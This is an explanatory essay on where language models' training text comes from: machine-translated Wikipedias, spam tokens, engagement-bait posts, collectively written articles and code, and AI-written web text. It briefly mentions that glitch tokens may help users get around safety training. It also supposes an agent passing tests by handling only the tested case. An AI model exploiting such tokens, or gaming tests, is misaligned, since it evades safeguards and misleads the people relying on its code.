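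Model developers use the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. *Nile-Chat* (2025), on a family of Egyptian Arabic models, lists a snapshot of more than 1.6 million pages and about 80 million words among its training data. The Egyptian part of FineWeb2 gave the same models 1.4 million documents and 439 million words, so Wikipedia supplied slightly more documents but far fewer words. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic models, describes using the Egyptian Wikipedia to prepare examples of long-document translation between Egyptian Arabic, standard Arabic and English. If those examples include a template-translated article, the model learns to reproduce Google Translate's version of an English page, though a preference for long documents should exclude many such articles.

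Even a widely spoken language, such as Egyptian Arabic with its more than 100 million speakers, can have this problem if little text in it is online. That is common for dialects that people speak at home but seldom write formally. The usual claim that a model imitates a language's speakers is least accurate for these languages. A model trained only on the Egyptian Arabic or Cebuano Wikipedia would mostly imitate Google Translate or Johansson's templates, respectively.

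### Newer translations in small Wikipedias

Translation software has improved since then and become easier to use. Kenneth Wehr, who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it. The edition had some 1,500 articles, in a language with about 57,000 speakers. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called the edition a mirage. Volunteers working on Wikipedia in four African languages told the magazine that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated portions.

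The magazine describes a loop in which translation systems learn a language from faulty pages and people then use those systems to write more pages. For many languages, developers have few alternatives to Wikipedia. In 2020 it supplied an estimated half or more of the training text for some systems translating Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona, and in 2022 a German team found that it was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. Editors can see the faulty pages, but their effect on translation systems is harder to establish, because companies keep much of their training data confidential and these figures don't measure how much worse the systems became.

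Large language models make different translation errors from older software. Wilson gives an old example in which Google Translate turned "village pump", the name of a Wikipedia discussion page, into a Portuguese phrase meaning "bomb the village", an error any Portuguese speaker would notice. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*, from early 2026, describes fluent text with false references. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays translators who use language models for most of the work. One draft, on a French noble family, cited a page of a book that didn't mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

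Wikipedia's editors responded by tightening the rules for the association's translators. A translator who receives four warnings within six months for unverifiable content will be blocked at the next offence, and editors may then delete that person's work. The association now also uses a second language model to check the translations. Enforcing such rules requires editors who can consult the cited book and read both languages, and an edition with a handful of volunteers may not have any. Translation tools have now reached most of Wikipedia. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) studies the effects of neural machine translation across more than 100 of its language communities.

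### Machine translation across the web

Outside Wikipedia, few pages state whether a person or a program translated them. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that a person might translate a page into one language, but that a page in a dozen languages probably went through software.

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. Its makers had used a neural network to represent each sentence as a point in a space shared by all the languages, then matched sentences that lay close together. Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger groups. If "hello" matches "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three belong to one group. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion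 groups.

| Languages in the group | Share of all grouped sentences | Average translation quality score | Average length in English (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1 percent, the share of grouped sentences that exist in at least three languages. This is not the share of the web that machines translated, because the collection includes only sentences with at least one translation, and each group includes the original. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4 percent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 percent of distinct French ones had a match in another language.

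The quality scores come from an automatic estimator trained on human ratings. They fell by about six points on average between the first row and the last. The size of the fall varied, but scores fell in all eight translation directions tested and for both short and long sentences. Thompson and colleagues take this as strong evidence that software produced the translations in the largest groups. In the ten languages with the least text, sentences belonged to groups of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most text. The researchers conclude that machine translation accounts for a large part of all web text in the smaller languages.

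To see what kind of text gets translated, Thompson and colleagues searched online for 100 English sentences on conversation or opinion from the largest groups. Most came from articles that took no expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no sign of having been translated. The most likely explanation is that someone publishes cheap English articles to earn advertising money, then has software translate them into many languages to earn more.

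This matters most in small languages. Suppose a publisher translates 100,000 such articles into 30 languages. They would make up 1 percent of all pages in a language with 10 million other pages, but two thirds in a language with 50,000 other pages. A model would learn the second language mainly from English advice columns, in the words that one translation program chose.

Two features of the sample push the estimate upwards. The network that matched sentences tends to give machine translations higher similarity scores than human ones, by up to four percentage points in tests by Thompson and colleagues, so ccMatrix probably contains too many machine translations. Common Crawl also follows links, and pages often link to their own translations. On the other hand, the network misses more matches in smaller languages. The total number of sentences was available for only 54 of the 90 languages,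 which leaves out the smallest ones. The thousands of languages that translation software doesn't support would not show the pattern at all. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots began to add their own text to the web.

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that exist in many languages. This would be a useful test for ordinary web pages, but it would not help with Lsjbot, whose articles come from a database and may have no English original. Thompson and colleagues also note that developers typically repeat Wikipedia several times during training because they regard it as good text. In Cebuano, this repetition would increase Lsjbot's share of the training text.

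### Bots and spam in the vocabulary

Companies seldom publish their training data, but a model's vocabulary can reveal some of it. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can read and write. Developers build it before training, usually by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters, or the bytes that encode them, and finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. It adds the joined piece to the list and repeats the process until the list reaches a chosen size. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the".

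A long string gets its own entry in a model's vocabulary only if it is very common in the sample text, regardless of who wrote it. OpenAI built a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and reused it for GPT-3. It includes "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a regular in a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Several other regulars also have entries, as does "TPPStreamerBot", a bot that posted updates about a crowd-controlled game of Pokémon. Yet many ordinary English words have no entry and must be split into pieces.

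These entries are good evidence about the sample, since the strings could hardly have got onto the list otherwise, but weaker evidence about the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset, and that some of its tokens then appear rarely or never in the data for the model. For instance, a developer might build the vocabulary from a raw crawl, then filter out the counting threads before training the model.

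A token that rarely appears in a model's training data can produce strange behaviour. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which start at arbitrary values and become useful only through training on text that contains the token. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that such "glitch tokens" can lead to invented or garbled answers and may help users get around a model's safety training. Odd behaviour therefore suggests that the counting forum was in the tokenizer's sample but mostly absent from the later training data.

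Chinese spam left similar traces. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models. A panel of experts helped define "polluted" tokens as undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Many come from pornographic and illegal gambling sites. One is the name of a Japanese pornographic actress and another translates as "big banana". These sites repeat such phrases across many pages to attract search engines. In English the merging process normally stops at a space, but Chinese is written without spaces, so a whole advertising phrase can become one token.

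*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* treats the polluted vocabulary entries as a sign of significant pollution in the Chinese training data, and also finds that GPT models cannot understand these entries. The developers may have removed the spam after building the vocabulary, which would explain both the entries and the models' failure to understand them. Alternatively, the models may have seen plenty of spam but learned little from it about meaning, because a phrase in a list of links has no informative context. In that case, they could still have learned to predict that one gambling phrase follows another. We can't determine which happened from the vocabulary alone.

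Either way, each of these entries takes a place in the vocabulary that a common Chinese word could have had, so the model needs slightly more tokens to handle ordinary Chinese text.

### Posts written for attention

People also write to suit algorithms. A social media post can win a large audience by being short and striking, and web crawls collect such posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training on these posts harms a model. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline that trivial online content supposedly causes in people.

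Xing and colleagues drew on a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while a control post had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the quality definition, a language model sorted posts into junk and high-quality text by topic and style, and its labels matched those of three graduate students 76 percent of the time. The researchers then trained four existing models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts. Afterwards they gave every model the same short round of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

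Across the four models, engagement junk lowered scores for reasoning, finding information in long texts and safety. The differences exceeded 0.3 in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them and adjusts for small samples. By convention that is a small to medium effect, but the estimate is uncertain because each group had only four models.

The clearest figures come from Llama 3 8B, which they trained on mixtures of engagement junk and control posts:

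| Share of junk | Science questions, reasoning step by step (% correct) | Long-text tasks, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| No Twitter training | 77.2 | 93.9 |

In every condition, more than 70 percent of the model's wrong answers to science questions contained no reasoning at all. After engagement junk, the figure was 84 percent. This is roughly what we would expect from imitation. At under 30 tokens each, 1.2 million tokens amounts to more than 40,000 posts, all of which end within a sentence or two. The model has learned to produce short texts, which leave no room for working out an answer.

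Length can't explain the whole effect, however. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, models trained on popular posts scored 16.6 points lower on the science questions than models trained on ignored ones. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10 points. Length mattered more for handling long texts and for safety. It remains unclear what popular posts have in common that would weaken reasoning.

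The damage was hard to undo. The affected model couldn't correct itself by criticising its own answers, but six rounds of criticism from a stronger model brought its rate of skipped reasoning almost back to the original level, which suggests it had kept some of the ability. After ten times as much instruction tuning, its score on the science questions was still 17 points below the original model's. Part of that gap wasn't caused by junk, since the model trained on control posts had also lost 5 points.

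The reported changes in personality are less convincing. The original Llama scored 2 out of 100 for psychopathy on a questionnaire built for language models. It scored 76 after training on engagement junk, but also rose to 40 after training on the matching control posts. When junk was defined by quality, the model scored 46 after training on pure junk, 9 with 80 percent junk and 26 with none. Safety scores were also unstable and fell even in the control groups, which fits earlier findings that almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals.

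The experiment is also limited evidence about junk in a web crawl, because the models saw the posts after their main training, with little else mixed in. In a normal corpus the same posts would be scattered among books, articles and code, and the model could learn to write briefly when the context looks like Twitter and at length elsewhere. The table supports this, since 20 percent junk did almost no harm compared with the control posts. When junk was defined by quality, even 80 percent junk left accuracy on the science questions unchanged, and only pure junk lowered it.

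## Wiki pages and code written by many people

Each of those Twitter posts came from a single account, but an article in one of the larger Wikipedia editions may have hundreds of authors, many of them anonymous and some of whom disagree with one another. Such an article is collectively authored, meaning that several people wrote and edited it, and none of them wrote all of it or necessarily endorses it. Most large computer programs are written in a similar way, except that other programs also rewrite and check the code.

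### How editors settle on one text

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles. The software keeps every earlier version, so any other editor can undo a change by restoring the previous text, which is called a revert. On the English edition, someone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours will usually be blocked, so editors who disagree have to argue on the article's talk page. Programs such as ClueBot NG also revert likely vandalism, often within seconds.

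Wikipedia's content rules limit what editors can argue about. Editors need a published source for anything that somebody might challenge, they may not add conclusions that no source has drawn, and they must present competing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. An editor's personal beliefs don't count under these rules. A manual of style covers dates, headings, tone and much else, and some volunteers go from article to article applying it.

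Suppose one editor believes an army had 40,000 men, another believes it had 25,000, and each can cite a respectable book. After a few reverts, they agree on "Estimates range from 25,000 to 40,000". Neither editor would have written that sentence alone, and it doesn't state what either of them believes.

Such compromises add up over a whole article. If an editor accepts each of an article's 100 statements with a probability of 95 percent, and the statements are independent, the chance that the editor accepts all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With twenty such editors, there is an 89 percent chance that none of them believes the whole article. Real doubts cluster, so the real chance would be lower, but editors can easily all tolerate an article that none of them fully believes.

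Model developers usually train on the current version of each wiki article, without its edit history or talk page. The model therefore learns, for example, a sentence giving a range of estimates without the editors' dispute that led to it. It also learns the house style, which is more regular than any one contributor's prose because many people have edited the articles to follow the same style manual.

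### Who is speaking

Philosophers use the word testimony for what we learn by being told. Some think we may believe a speaker by default. Others, called reductionists, think we need a positive reason to consider the speaker reliable. Neither view was designed for a text whose speaker is hard to identify.

The philosopher Tollefsen (2007) argues in *Group testimony* that we can assess what a group tells us by monitoring the trustworthiness of the group itself and drawing on what we already know about groups of that kind. She rejects both believing a group by default and the demand that we check its members one by one. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (Tollefsen, 2009), she treats Wikipedia itself as the source of testimony and asks how anybody could assess so unusual a source. A reader can, for instance, compare a sample of articles with specialist reference works without knowing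 who wrote them.

Goodwin argues in *The Authority of Wikipedia* that if we should rely on people only for what they know, we should never trust Wikipedia, because we cannot tell what its anonymous contributors know. She offers a practical reason to trust it instead, which is that its contributors are passionate about the project and its design makes that passion visible.

Tollefsen's approach seems the better guide to what a model can learn from these pages, because a training corpus doesn't record how devoted the editors were. But an article's style marks it as encyclopedic, and the corpus contains much other text that agrees or disagrees with its statements. A network can learn a connection between the style and the agreement, and it then learns the habits of the group of editors working under its rules.

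### Models as summaries of a culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should not think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes many facts about supply and demand in one figure, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. They argue that a model is similarly an incomplete but usable summary of its training text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

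Shalizi (2025), the statistician among them, describes language models on his website as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the same collaboration, compares them both to libraries and languages and to markets and bureaucracies.

This account of what a model imitates is more accurate than the idea that it imitates a person. But it describes the training text as something people produced, which is only partly true of a corpus that contains Lsjbot's articles and gambling spam. The claim that models are not agents is a separate one. Developers now run the same models as coding agents, and knowing where a model's training text came from is not enough to tell what a system built around it can do.

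The comparison with prices also conflates two ways of pooling what people know. Buyers and sellers respond to one another until they arrive at a price, much as the two editors responded to each other until they had a sentence. People whose separate texts end up in a training corpus don't work out a shared answer. If three historians write that the army had 40,000 men and a fourth writes 25,000, a model that learns the proportions gives 25,000 a quarter of the time. Nothing in those four texts trains it to write that estimates vary, though other text might.

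### What temperature does to a split vote

The temperature setting turns these proportions into something like a vote. If p(a) is the share of writers who give the answer a, the standard formula for sampling at temperature T amounts to

P(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the answers. At T = 0.5 the program squares each share and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 70 percent of writers answer a question correctly and that the other 30 percent split evenly over three errors. The squares are 0.49 for the right answer and 0.01 for each error, so the model is right 0.49/0.52, or about 94 percent, of the time. It has become more reliable than the writers, though it has learned nothing beyond what they wrote.

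If instead 60 percent of the writers share one misconception and 40 percent are right, the squares of these shares are 0.36 and 0.16. The model then repeats the misconception 69 percent of the time, more often than the writers do. The table gives the chance of a correct answer in both cases and in a third, where only a minority of writers are right but the errors are scattered.

| What the writers say | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
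|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, three errors with 10% each | 70% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 30% right, fourteen errors with 5% each | 30% | 72% | 99% |
| 40% right, one misconception with 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% |

A low temperature favours the most common answer, even if only a minority gives it. This helps when people make different mistakes but does harm when they make the same one. On Wikipedia, one editor with a good source can overrule ten who share a misconception, which a temperature setting cannot do.

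The vote is also cruder than the table suggests. Every copy of a text counts as a vote, as it does in the training loss, and because the model chooses one token at a time, the votes are for wordings rather than opinions. Suppose 60 percent of writers are right but begin their answers in three equally common ways, while the other 40 percent all make the same mistake in the same words. At T = 0.5, the model makes the mistake 57 percent of the time, because squaring the probabilities gives 0.16 for the mistake and 0.04 for each of the three correct openings.

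### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess gave researchers a way to test whether such a vote can lift a model above everybody who taught it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the title word for a model that scores better than the best of its sources. They first proved that this cannot happen at a temperature of 1 if each source is equally likely to answer any given question. The model then reproduces the average of the sources, and an average can't exceed the best. Lowering the temperature can produce transcendence if the most common answer is better than what the best single source provides. (Their proofs apply the temperature to the probabilities themselves instead of to their logarithms. At T = 0.5 that version would give 53 percent in the first row of the table, but both versions approach the most common answer as T falls to zero.)

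Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games played between January and October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters giving the moves and the result. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

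At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they played no better than the players they were trained on. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This is what we would expect if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, with few of them making the same blunder.

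The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the groups with higher rating caps. If the stronger players overlook the same things, voting preserves the oversight, as in the last row of the table. Zhang and colleagues add that cancelling out errors gives no evidence that a model can find a solution beyond any human expert.

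### Writers who keep to their subject

Models can outperform their sources in another way, even at a temperature of 1. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that everyone is equally likely to write about everything. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions, each scores 60 percent. If each writes half the text in each field, a model that learns from them also scores 60 percent. But if the lawyer writes nine tenths of the legal text and the cryptographer writes nine tenths of the cryptography text, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84 percent.

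With two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test. The condition requires people to write more about what they know better. Much of the web meets it, but some clearly doesn't, because misconceptions are common among people who like to talk about the subject.

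To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the facts, and invented experts who each held a mixture of true and corrupted facts. The experts wrote in simple template sentences. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A version of GPT-2 trained on their texts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, while at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. When the experts had specialities and kept to them, the model was almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, even though each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

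The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who a person's spouse is and another where that spouse was born, and the model had to give the spouse's birthplace directly. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on word statistics. Varying the phrasing of the underlying facts raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model could write out the connecting fact first, it scored above 60 percent, because each step was then known to at least one expert.

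Encyclopedia articles have some of this benefit before training starts. Editors with different specialities work on different paragraphs, and they have already put details about a person's spouse and birthplace on linked pages.

### Truthful personas

A model need not repeat a shared misconception if the people who hold it write differently from those who don't. Suppose again that 60 percent are wrong and 40 percent right, and that 70 percent of the right answers but only 20 percent of the wrong ones appear in formal prose. Then 0.28/0.40, or 70 percent, of the answers in formal texts are right. At T = 0.5, the model is right about 84 percent of the time in a formal context, compared with 31 percent without that context.

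*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models group many writers into a truthful persona. No writer is right about everything, but the ones who are usually right may share enough features for a model to group them together. The model can then carry truthfulness over from one subject to another.

Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, the question set on which the Professor Smith prompt also improved results. They trained Alpaca, a small assistant model, on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 percent with an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent with human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10 percent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not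 help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

Some of the effect of training on truthful answers may still be specific to TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Training on falsehoods carried over more clearly, cutting the score to 31 percent.

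They also built a small arithmetic setting where they could switch the grouping on and off. Several agents write equations with invented operators, each with a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. When some agents were reliably truthful about all the operators and others reliably false, a network shown a new agent's true answers for three operators predicted true answers for the fourth. When the agents' truthfulness followed no common pattern, it predicted false answers for the same agent. In the first case, simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state before it wrote either one. Further training might therefore need only to change which answer the model picks.

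These results show that a model can learn more from a disputed question than how many people are on each side. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. Alpaca may lack such a conception too, since the features that mark its truthful persona could be as shallow as a formal writing style.

### Code from many hands

Programmers also work on shared text, and Git, the system they usually use to track versions, can list who last changed each line of a file. Code corpora normally contain the files without that list, so a function that five people patched over ten years reaches the model as one continuous piece of writing.

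Some of the text in a project's code comes from software rather than from any listed contributor. Many projects run an automatic formatter, such as gofmt for Go or Black for Python, which puts code into a fixed layout. After a formatter's first run over an old project, Git may name whoever ran it as the last person to change thousands of lines they never read. Like the fixed text of a template, this layout adds little to a model's loss, which comes mainly from what people still choose, such as names, comments and the method of solving the problem.

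Other files come entirely from programs. A developer describes a data format in a few lines, and a generator turns the description into hundreds of lines of code. In Go, such files carry a "DO NOT EDIT" comment. Package managers write lock files, which list the exact version of every library a project uses, often with a hash for each. A lock file is in effect another template, and a model can only memorise or invent the hashes that go in its slots.

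Developers also copy whole files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) mapped duplicates across 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding those that GitHub listed as forks. The projects contained 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, of which only 85 million were distinct. In JavaScript just 6 percent were distinct, largely because people had uploaded folders of other people's libraries along with their own code. Without deduplication, a model would therefore learn JavaScript mostly from a few popular libraries.

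People who build code corpora try to filter out generated files. For Codex, an early OpenAI code model, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files. They removed files that looked automatically generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. Rules like these catch machine-written data tables more reliably than short generated files with tidy lines.

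*SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on an open code model of the same name, found that training only on projects with at least five stars, GitHub's version of a like, made the model significantly worse, while removing near-duplicates more strictly made it better. Users give stars to projects, so filtering out unpopular projects also removes code by many different programmers.

### Bugs as part of the target

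Public code contains mistakes, and training a model to predict it rewards reproducing the common ones. Jesse and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested Codex and similar models at places where Java programmers had made, and later fixed, a mistake in a single statement. The models reproduced the known bug word for word up to twice as often as the known correction. The test covers only places where a person had made a mistake, so it does not measure how often the models make mistakes in general, but it suggests that they tend to make mistakes where people do, as they would repeat a misconception that many people share.

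Context affects how buggy a model's code is, just as it affects how truthful its answers are. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap in quality between code written after buggy examples and code written after correct ones grew with the size of the model. A model that is better at prediction is better at picking up signs of a careless programmer and continuing in the same style. These were early models, and developers have since trained later ones heavily on whether their programs work, which is a different objective from predicting what programmers wrote.

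### How much code AI writes

Language models write a growing share of the code in this mixture. Daniotti et al. (2026) made the most careful estimate for the early years by training a classifier to distinguish human-written code from model-written code. Their human examples were mostly Python functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the machine examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. Both sets therefore performed the same tasks, so the classifier had to rely on how the code was written.

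Daniotti et al. applied a classifier for AI-written code to 5 million functions that 160,097 developers had contributed to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI had written about 29 percent of new Python functions by developers in the United States. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* puts the 2022 figure at 5 percent. The share at the end of 2024 was 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, 20 percent in India, and lower in China and Russia. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27 percent. The classifier is good but not perfect, and it was somewhat less accurate on code from models released after the study period.

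Since then developers have moved from tools that complete a function to agents that carry out a whole task. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes a record year as developers built with agents. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of GitHub pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review before merging) in March 2026 and of more than 40 percent, or 110 million, in September.

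Other counts are much lower because they rely on the marks that agents leave. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026 across a million important open-source repositories. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits (individual saved changes) attributed to AI grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percent of activity in a set of projects between December 2025 and March 2026, excluding conventional bots. The share is larger when measured by project instead of by change. *Agentic Much?* found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026.

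Anyone can delete such a mark, and code pasted from a chat window never had one, so these counts are best read as minimums. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found that agents' contributions are larger than people's, so a count of changes understates the agents' share of the text.

AI seems to write an even larger share of companies' private code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google reached 75 percent in April, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. The article also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 percent of their 2025 code. None of these figures measures the share of AI code in a training corpus, which also contains decades of older files.

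### What compilers, tests and reviewers let through

Unlike most other text, code can fail an automatic check before anyone publishes it. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, stops with an error if a bracket is missing or, in many languages, if the program uses a word where a number is required. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A project may run all its tests automatically on each pull request and block any change that fails.

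These checks change the mix of code that a later model learns from. Suppose that 60 percent of an agent's drafts are correct, 25 percent contain an error that the compiler or the tests catch, and 15 percent contain an error that they miss. If developers discard the drafts that fail, the share of correct drafts rises to 80 percent, but the share with a hidden error also rises, from 15 to 20 percent. These hidden errors are ones that nobody thought to test for, such as a security hole or a wrong result on an unusual input. If the agent instead repairs the drafts that fail, the quality of the code depends heavily on how it repairs them, because a program can pass a test by handling only the tested case.

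Much public code has passed no such check, and the only filter was someone's decision to upload it. Python reports many mistakes only when the faulty line runs, and GitHub has a lot of homework and abandoned experiments with no tests.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the tests miss, and agents have given them more to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, including coding activity, task records and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. AI World, however, found that rejected contributions had fallen relative to accepted ones in the open-source repositories it studied. Both can be true if reviewers send more drafts back for changes and then accept the revised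 versions. The text that reaches the public archive, and that later models train on, would then be an agent's draft that may have been revised in response to compiler errors, test failures and comments from a busy reviewer.

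## Text written by earlier language models

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used language models to write web pages and code, so a model trained on a recent crawl learns partly from text that earlier models wrote. Estimates of the AI-written share range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### A tenth, a third or a half

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) covers 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector, a model trained to tell AI writing from human writing, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35 percent.

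In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new websites. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, took the earliest saved copy of each page and tested its longest paragraph. They estimated that about 35 percent of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The highest estimate, 50 percent of new articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm.

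| Study | Pages in the sample | What counted as AI | Detector | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | Written or substantially edited by AI | Open Pangram | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after November 2022 | Written or substantially edited by AI | Open Pangram | 35% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | About 35% (mid-2025) |
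| Graphite | Dated English articles and listicles of at least 100 words | Mostly AI | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% (early 2026) |

The age of the pages explains the gap between the two Pew figures. If 35 percent held for all pages newer than ChatGPT, those pages would need to be about 29 percent of the snapshot to give 10 percent overall. But the 35 percent is based on few pages. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, or at most 1,500 of the 10,000 from July 2026, and they are not a random subset of the web.

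Graphite's sample is narrower still, because it includes only pages with a tag in their code marking them as articles, which publishers often add to help search engines. This leaves out most shops, forums and company home pages, and probably favours publishers who want search traffic and so have a reason to produce articles cheaply. The 50 percent figure is best read as applying to that kind of publishing.

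Graphite also found that AI's share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Bestvater and colleagues found that AI's share of .com pages rose from 6.6 percent in late 2025 to 9.4 percent in 2026. Both can be true, because if AI writes half of all new articles every year, its share of the whole archive keeps rising for as long as older pages make up most of it. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped switching to AI because AI articles do poorly in search. The flat share could also mean that people are editing more AI drafts enough for detectors to miss them, and Graphite did not test its detectors on edited drafts.

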